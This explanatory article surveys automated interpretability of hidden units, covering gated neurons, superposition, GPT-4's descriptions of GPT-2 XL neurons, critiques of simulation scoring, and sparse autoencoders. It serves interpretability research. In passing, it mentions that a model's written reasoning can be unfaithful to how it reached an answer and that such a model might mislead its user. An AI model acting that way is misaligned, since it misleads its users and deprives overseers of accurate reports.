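# Automated interpretability of hidden units, compared with extracting a network's internal content as sentences

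## Hidden units and two ways to learn what a network computes

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to describe what the individual parts of a neural network do, and to test those descriptions. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behavior. Developers design a language model's training process, but the training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Automated interpretability starts from hidden units, the internal elements of a network that each output one number per input. An AI system writes a short description of a unit, such as "responds to the names of months", and a test checks whether the description predicts the unit's numbers. A second family of proposals aims instead to extract the network's internal content as sentences, ideally true ones.

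### A neuron in a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

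A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. In older transformers, a neuron compares the residual stream with one learned input vector and passes the result through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated designs, which give each neuron two input vectors. GEGLU and SwiGLU were the best at predicting missing text when the number of parameters and the amount of computation were held equal. Shazeer had no theory of why they worked. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design in modern language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

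The activation of a SwiGLU neuron, meaning the number it outputs on a given token, is

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP, and "gate" and "up" are the neuron's two input vectors. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is large and positive when two vectors point in the same direction, and negative when they point in opposite directions. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, shrinks large negative numbers to nearly zero, and never falls below about −0.28.

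Each neuron also has one output vector, which is fixed after training. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the product to the residual stream (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026, *GLUScope*). The product therefore lies along the same line on every token, and only its size and sign vary.

Suppose that on some token the gate input is 2.0 and the up value is −1.5. SiLU(2.0) is about 1.76, and 1.76 times −1.5 is about −2.64, so the neuron adds −2.64 times its output vector. If adding the output vector raises the probability of some word, the neuron lowers that probability here. With an up value of +1.5, the activation would be about +2.64 and the neuron would raise it. A SwiGLU neuron therefore has two poles, one for each sign of its activation, and the texts that produce strong positive activations may have nothing in common with those that produce strong negative ones. ReLU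 neurons have only the positive pole, so a method built for them will miss what a gated neuron does at its negative pole.

The sign of the activation is ambiguous too, because two negative values also multiply to a positive one. For example, a gate input of −2.0 and an up value of −1.5 give an activation of about +0.36. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on some 20 million tokens and studied a last-layer neuron whose output vector lies close to the model's direction for the word "again". Both of its input vectors point roughly the opposite way, so they expected the gate and up values to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But 67.7% of the activations combined a positive gate with a negative up value, usually before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" appeared when both values were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time.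 The strongest of these activations came where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, for instance after "once". None exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so looking only at the largest activations would have missed the neuron's clearest behavior.

That is one neuron, chosen as a demonstration, but there is some wider evidence that negative gate inputs matter. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports an experiment on several families of language models. The researchers picked a few neurons per layer that give very different outputs to similar inputs, and blocked only their negative gate inputs. The models became markedly worse at predicting text.

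### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons are hard to describe briefly because they are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked it out in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They take a feature to be a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. This direction can coincide with a single neuron or run across many. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows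 exponentially with n. A network that can tolerate small errors therefore has room for far more features than neurons.

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, stored in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. If A alone is present at strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are therefore 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are called interference, which is harmless here because a ReLU sets both to zero and leaves A's reading unchanged.

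If A and B are both present, they interfere with each other, and both read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their vectors cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, a network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

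The same triangle shows how superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. If the two dimensions are two neurons and A lies along the first, the first neuron's activation is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is. The second neuron's activation is 0 for A, about 0.87 for B and about −0.87 for C. Someone who inspected either neuron alone would see it respond to more than one feature, even though the three features are distinct.

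It is less certain how far this applies to large models. The toy networks stored artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that polysemantic neurons are not by themselves evidence of superposition. The question matters because, if features are spread across neurons, then neurons are the wrong things to describe. This idea led much of the field to sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) dispute the premise and hold that most neurons are suitable to describe as they are.

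### Why inspection by hand did not scale

Researchers first collected the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what those inputs had in common. In early image networks this often worked, and some neurons clearly detected curves. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaced this inspection with a comparison to labeled data. It compared the places where a unit fired with image regions that people had labeled, and gave the unit the label that fit best. MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, produced free-form descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize its rule as choosing the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions that activate the neuron. This rule favors a description that is much more likely for those regions than for images in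 general, so it counts against vague descriptions that would suit any image.

Labels can be used to find only the concepts that somebody thought to label, and inspection takes a person's time for every unit. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. At five minutes a neuron, inspecting them all would take 25,600 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Recording the activations takes much less time. Gerstner and Schütze needed about five days on a single graphics processor to record them for every neuron in OLMo-7B, but their website displays only a few of those neurons because no human could look at them all.

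People also see patterns that are not there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same internal directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. It also notes that the strongest examples tend to suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction. Using an AI system to interpret the examples removes the shortage of labor but does not solve this problem.

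### Two routes

One approach starts by describing individual units. Sharkey and colleagues break it into three steps: divide the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test whether the hypothesis predicts anything. Researchers can then join the units into circuits, sets of connected units that together produce a behavior. One advantage is that every claim concerns a specific part of the network, so an experimenter can set that part to zero and see whether the predicted change follows. The drawback is that a correct description of every neuron would be a very long list, and the answer to a question such as "is this model misleading its user?" may depend on thousands of the entries and on how they combine.

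The other route is to extract the network's content as sentences. Proposals of this kind use the network's activations, rather than asking the model or reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. Reading that reasoning makes no direct use of the network's internals, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which it was not entirely faithful to the process that produced the answer. In one version of the activation-based approach, a researcher takes activations from one run of a model and inserts them into another run, perhaps of a different model, with a prompt to put their content into words. A person can read the result at once, and it can cover a pattern spread over many units. However, it is harder to say which part of the network such a sentence is about, and so harder to test the sentence. Its fluency is not evidence that it is correct, because a language model writes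 fluently whether or not the activations contain what the sentence asserts.

### Four questions

Both methods produce statements about a network, but the statements can answer quite different questions. For example, a language model's training text might often give Sydney as the capital of Australia, and one of the model's neurons might be involved in processing that claim.

- What makes the unit fire? Text that is about to name Australia's capital.
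- What does the unit cause? A higher probability for the word "Sydney".
- What does the network represent as true? Perhaps that Sydney is the capital. Perhaps that Canberra is, and that people often write "Sydney".
- What is true? The capital is Canberra.

Most work on neurons has studied when they fire. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and collects the strongest activations, which shows what kind of text correlates with a unit's activation. To learn what a unit causes, one examines its output vector, or changes its activation and observes the effect on the model's output. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 language models and finds many that act on the same thing they detect. Some detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, and these dominate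 in the early and middle layers. Others remove the direction they detect, which becomes more common in later layers. "Fires on references to Sydney" would be an accurate description of a neuron of either kind, but it would not show whether the neuron makes the model more or less likely to write about Sydney.

A full account of when a unit fires and what effects it has does not settle what the network represents as true. The neuron in the example would make "Sydney" more likely whether the network represents Sydney or Canberra as Australia's capital, because a language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Telling these hypotheses apart would require a further test, such as whether the model relies on Canberra when it works out where the Australian parliament meets. Proposals to elicit latent knowledge, meaning what a network represents internally but may not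 report, are meant to address this problem.

Unlike the others, the last question cannot be answered by examining the network. A method might accurately report that a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the extracted sentence would still be false. Anyone can look up a capital, but part of the appeal of extracting knowledge from networks, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, lies in fields where networks outperform human methods, such as predicting protein structure. A biologist who obtained a new claim about protein folding this way would have nowhere to look it up and would still have to test it in the laboratory.

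## GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) was the largest early attempt to automate the description of neurons. It used GPT-4 to describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions. GPT-2 XL was small and old by then, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. Its neurons are ungated, and each applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to a single input value. The result never falls below about −0.17, so a method that looks only at strong positive activations loses little in this model. The first objections came within the year, and later work revised both the method and the conclusions people drew from it.

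### Describe, simulate, score

The method uses a language model in two roles, as an explainer and as a simulator. GPT-4 filled both.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the procedure and describe how it starts in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training text through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens each followed by its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and the 20 strongest. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces one result, in which GPT-4 described a neuron in the fifth layer as responding to citations. The neuron did fire on a reference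 to the Testament of Moses with chapter and verse.

In the second step, GPT-4 sees the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. It does not see the real activations, so it can do well only if the description contains the right information. The third step compares the predictions with the real activations. The simulation score is the correlation between the two series:

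score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

Here a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means the simulation does not help predict the neuron's activation.

For example, suppose that GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to days of the week, and that the new text has five tokens:

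| | See | you | Monday | or | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. Subtracting the average leaves −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0 in the first row and −2, −1, 7, −2 and −2 in the second. The products of matching entries add up to 52, and the squares in the two rows add up to 48 and 62. The score is 52 divided by the square root of 48 × 62, or about 0.95.

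This score is nearly perfect, although the description doesn't indicate that the neuron also responds, more weakly, to "tomorrow". Almost all of the score comes from "Monday", and the correlation across the other four tokens is about −0.33. A high score therefore shows mainly that a description predicts the neuron's strongest activations.

The choice of test text matters for the same reason. Atkinson and Feucht explain that neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. For this reason, the OpenAI team scored descriptions on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts with very strong activations, as well as on random text alone. They also checked whether a description might help the simulator through coded wording that means nothing to a person, but people who compared descriptions preferred the ones that scored well.

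A correlation of activations leaves out what the neuron does to the model's output. The team had a more direct test for this, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. The experimenter runs GPT-2 XL with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measures how far the next-token probabilities move. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For comparison, the experimenter also fixes the neuron at its average activation:

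ablation score = 1 − (divergence with simulated activations) / (divergence with the average activation)

Both divergences are averages over many texts. If the simulated activations disturb the output a quarter as much as the constant does, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the description is no better than the constant. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and the team mostly used the correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the description predicts the activations well enough to preserve the neuron's effect, not what that effect is.

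### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Most of the descriptions scored badly, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. These neurons are well under 1% of the total, and OpenAI added that most of them "are not very interesting". Bills and colleagues found some of the more interesting ones, including neurons that respond to similes, by comparing the descriptions with a simpler baseline that uses only the identity of each token.

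Scores were lower in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were in the early layers. Neurons in larger models also scored much worse than those in smaller ones, and OpenAI suggested that the larger models' later layers might be harder to explain.

Scores rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable, and GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that the human descriptions also scored low, so matching human writers would not have produced high scores. Scores also rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions. GPT-4 proposed inputs that might contradict a description, the researchers ran them through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 rewrote the description based on the activations. Training models with different activation functions also made their neurons easier to describe.

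OpenAI later discovered that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of GELU from the original. According to the notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the median error in GPT-2 small's activations was 0.009. An error that small probably doesn't affect the overall result.

OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. Some neurons may behave in ways too complex for a short description, or respond to concepts for which people have no words. The descriptions cover when a neuron fires, but not its effects or the mechanism that makes it fire. Without the mechanism, even a high-scoring description reports only a correlation, which may fail on unfamiliar text. The procedure also needed a great deal of computation. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 with earlier methods would cost about $200,000.

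### Errors among the best-scoring descriptions

A low average score might not matter much if high scores reliably indicated good descriptions. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

In their observational mode, they took each description as a claim that the neuron fires (has an activation above zero) on all inputs that fit the description and on no others. To test whether it fires on all fitting inputs, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one into a sentence. To test whether it fires on any others, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fit. They checked the test sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

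The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their descriptions (the precision), and 50% of the inputs on which they fired fit the descriptions (the recall). The F1 score, a kind of average of the two, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. GPT-4's descriptions therefore contained real information, but they were wrong too often for anyone to rely on a single one.

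Part of the gap comes from a difference in standards. OpenAI claimed only that these descriptions accounted for a neuron's strongest activity, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. In the example above, overlooking "tomorrow" would count as much as overlooking "Monday". This makes recall look worse than it would for strong activations alone. It does not explain the low precision, because any positive activation counted as a success, and more than a third of the inputs that fit the descriptions produced none.

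The simulation score missed such errors because it was computed on only ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The "2001" half is wrong, but it can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 0.5% when p is one in a thousand. The remedy is to test a description on inputs chosen because they fit it, as Huang and colleagues did.

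In their sample, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher did not tend to have a higher F1; the correlation was −0.1. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range would be weak in any case. Still, the scores would not have helped anyone find the most reliable descriptions in this group.

Human judgment was not an obvious replacement for simulation scores. Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original work. They compared the descriptions with the activations on OpenAI's website, without knowing which prompt had produced which description, and gave those from the original prompt an average of 4.37 out of 5. In their own simulations, however, neurons from the same group averaged 0.23. The simulator, a version of GPT-3.5, may have made poor use of good descriptions, or the raters may have been too generous,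 since there was already evidence that people are easily satisfied.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

That evidence came from the BERT experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the final-layer vector that represents a whole sentence. They call each of its 768 entries a neuron, although each is a coordinate of the residual stream and not an MLP neuron.

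Among questions from the website Quora, the ones with the highest values for entry 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot's attack on a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters were taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

To see how common this was, two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The result for random directions is the most damaging, because there is no reason to expect BERT to use a random direction for anything. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore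 weak evidence that a unit stands for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the top examples along almost any direction tend to be near each other and share a subject. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6. Some meanings were consistent across datasets, but in only 1.9% of the combinations of word and entry that the researchers checked did the word become steadily more or less frequent along the entry in all four datasets.

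It is hard to say how much this affected the work on GPT-2 XL. OpenAI drew its excerpts from GPT-2's own training text, which is more varied than Quora questions or novels. But the excerpts for writing and for testing a description came from the same source, so the score could not reveal whether a neuron's apparent meaning held only in that text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote one particular next token, partly defends the use of top examples. It argues that such neurons are likely to behave consistently, and that a pattern means more when the examples come from several kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind. The reliability of human ratings was still a research problem in 2025, when *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan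 and colleagues) introduced a cheaper and more accurate way to collect them that goes beyond the top examples.

### Poor descriptions and polysemantic neurons

Better test inputs expose errors but do not show their causes, so Huang and colleagues looked at individual cases. One neuron, described as "days of the week", also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the weekdays that failed to activate it did not follow "on". GPT-4's description left out the preposition. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "drastic impact" as on "negligible impact", so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. In both cases the fault was in the description, and a better one would have been just as short.

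Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions with recall errors and found opposites of this kind in at least six. In most of the errors, the neuron fired on inputs that were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent group, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron. GPT-4 could have avoided some of these errors by listing several meanings, but a method that produces one short statement per neuron will do badly on a neuron with five meanings.

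Ambiguous wording was also a problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Until someone decides, there is no fact about whether the description is correct for "mozzarella". They conclude that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English. That would make the claims precise, but the descriptions would lose much of their appeal, because not everyone could read them.

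The format of GPT-4's prompt was probably not a major cause of the low scores. Lee and colleagues gave the explainer plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, without any numbers. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it rose from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the margin of error. Their simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, so these averages are not comparable with the original 0.15, but they suggest that a tidier prompt would not have helped GPT-4 much. Researchers later trained explainer models specifically for the task.

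The best evidence against using neurons as the unit to describe came from an OpenAI experiment that Atkinson and Feucht summarize. The team looked for directions in activation space that are easy to describe, whether or not they were single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on the mixture of strong and random excerpts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

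This fits the idea that the model's concepts lie along directions across many neurons. But the procedure changes the direction to suit the description, so it might also find directions that are easy to describe but that GPT-2 XL never uses. The high scores show that easily described directions exist, but not that they are the right units.

### Whether the neurons carry the concepts

All of this concerns when neurons fire. In their intervention mode, Huang and colleagues asked whether a neuron carries the concept in its description, meaning that changing the neuron's activation changes the model's answer. In their example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is" and the right answer is 2024. The experimenter runs the model on this prompt but sets the neuron's activation to its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer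 is still 2024, the neuron does not determine which year the model uses here.

They picked six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each concept they devised two tasks that GPT-2 XL could perform, such as naming a country's capital, and made 256 pairs of prompts per task. They replaced the activations of groups of neurons as well as single neurons, in some cases across several layers. To form a group, they ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score for the concept and took the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them.

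Groups selected this way changed the answer about as often as random groups of the same size, except on numbers, where GPT-4's descriptions did better than chance. Replacing all the neurons affected every task, so the MLP layers did contain the information. Huang and colleagues also selected neurons by a simple statistic, favoring those with high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on the test's other tokens. These groups were far more effective than GPT-4's. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The comparison is a little unfair, since the statistic uses the test inputs and GPT-4 did not have access to them. It still shows that suitable neurons existed and that GPT-4's descriptions were not a reliable way to find them.

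Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron was enough to change the answer. This is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it may seem, because the test registers only a changed answer, not a shift in probability. If a model spreads the year over several hundred neurons, each can contribute to the answer and still fail the test. An observational result also suggests that the information is widely spread. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations of 16 neurons whether an input fits a description. Its F1 was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose descriptions were most similar to the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer.

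Huang and colleagues, like many of the researchers who turned to sparse autoencoders, concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best units for understanding what causes a model's behavior. But the neurons, the descriptions and the score behind the 2023 results were all imperfect, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the neurons. In 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire re-audited GPT-2 XL and claimed that most of its neurons have one main function.

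## Labeled features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to describe by training models without superposition, a proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that they made activations very sparse, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

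They explain the failure with a small calculation. Suppose that every text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, that each feature determines a different next token, and that the model has a single on-or-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimizes loss, so it favors the polysemantic neuron.

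Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations. They then described the SAE's hidden units, which they call features, instead of the model's neurons.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x from the language model and computes a list of feature activations, f. The decoder uses f to rebuild the vector:

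f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction that the encoder looks for in x. Each column of W_dec is a direction of length 1 that the decoder adds to the result, multiplied by the feature's activation. The two b terms are constant offsets. There are usually many more features than entries in x, but only a few should be active at once. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize

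loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. It keeps the SAE from discarding information. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the feature activations (which are never negative), weighted by λ.

The earlier triangle of three features in two dimensions shows why the loss needs both terms. When A alone is present at strength 1, feature activations of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the vector exactly. So do activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is λ in the first and 2.5λ in the second, so training leads to the first, which has only one active feature. The penalty also has the unwanted effect of shrinking correct activations. The loss is lowest when A's activation is 1 − λ/2, slightly below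 the true value. TopK SAEs, a later design, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

The loss has no term for meaning or for what the language model does with x afterwards. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct the activations sparsely are also the ones the model uses.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. GPT-2 XL has 600 times as many neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

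Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric ran from 0 to 14 and covered how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it agreed with both the activations and the unit's effect on the next token. He saw examples from 11 intervals spanning the whole range of activation, not only the strongest ones. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it.

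The gap is large, but it comes from a small sample (412 intervals from 162 features and neurons) scored by a single rater who had a stake in the method. A test using Anthropic's language model Claude gave some support. Given a description of when a unit fires, Claude had to pick out the tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

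One feature fires on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, as in DNA sequences, and makes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC" more likely. The neuron with the most similar activations responds mainly to other things. The feature's effect matches its trigger, which is better evidence for the DNA label than the trigger alone, because the SAE's training did not use the effects. This match was also unusually easy to check because, in a one-layer model, the MLP's output goes straight into the next-token prediction. In a deep model, dozens of layers may transform that output first.

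The experimenter chooses the number of features, and this choice changes what the features are. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, while an SAE with 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text, a distinction Bricken and colleagues had not thought to look for. They conjecture that a small SAE merges related features that a larger one separates, but their experiment does not show where the splitting would end.

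### Scoring descriptions by the million

SAEs for larger models soon had far more features than people could rate. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) at EleutherAI built an open-source pipeline to describe such features automatically, presented in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, the larger Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and wrote a description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were concise but often failed on weaker ones, while those based on the whole range were sometimes too broad.

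To score descriptions, Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler yes-or-no tasks. A typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of excerpts, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires, rather than how strongly. In detection, a language model reads the description and judges which excerpts activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces a version of the prompt in which the model sees a property such as "male pronouns" and answers 1 or 0 for each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on them.

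These tests catch different errors. Many features in Anthropic's model respond to "the" in one kind of text, such as mathematical prose. The description "the word 'the'" would score well on fuzzing, since a mark on any other word is wrong, but badly on detection, since almost every excerpt contains "the".

Two further tests are cheaper or faster but less reliable. Surprisal scoring checks whether the description helps a language model predict the excerpts that activate the feature. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to each excerpt. Paulo and colleagues compared each method's scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding scoring were both near 0.3. With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost about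 $590 per 100,000 features, fuzzing about $680, and the cheapest form of simulation $3,600.

A good score on such a test can still be misleading, because the testers used equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts. Suppose a scorer, given a description of the feature, accepts 90% of the activating excerpts and 5% of the others. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 92.5%. But if only 100 of a million ordinary excerpts activate the feature, the scorer would accept 90 of those and about 50,000 others, so over 99% of the excerpts it accepts would not activate the feature. Randomly chosen non-activating excerpts are also easy to reject, so a partly wrong description such as "year 2000 and 2001" could also score well. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of non-activating excerpts needs work.

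### Describing what a feature does

Some features have an obvious effect and no obvious trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma whose activation makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it share no simple property, and its detection score was only 0.6. They devised intervention scoring for such cases:

score = average log P(description | text written with the feature steered) − average log P(description | ordinary text)

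In intervention scoring, the experimenter steers the model along the feature's direction while it writes, and a second model estimates how probable the description is given the resulting text. If the description is "words about reputation" and the steered text is full of such words, the score is high. A strong enough push could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe, so the researchers compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on intervention scoring. A low score on the usual tests may therefore mean that the feature is better described by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it.

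Gur-Arieh and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with output-centric descriptions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that they multiply the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature promotes most directly. A language model uses these tokens when writing the description.

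Liu and Deng interpret each feature by the tokens it promotes and the input tokens that switch it on, without a describing model or any text. They find the input tokens by comparing the feature's encoder direction with the embedding, the matrix that holds each token's input vector. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

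About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models qualified when judged by the tokens they promote. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. When Llama's features were judged by their input tokens instead, the share was high in the early layers and almost zero after the first third of the model. A method that reads only outputs would miss these early features. The exact shares mean little because Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the thresholds.

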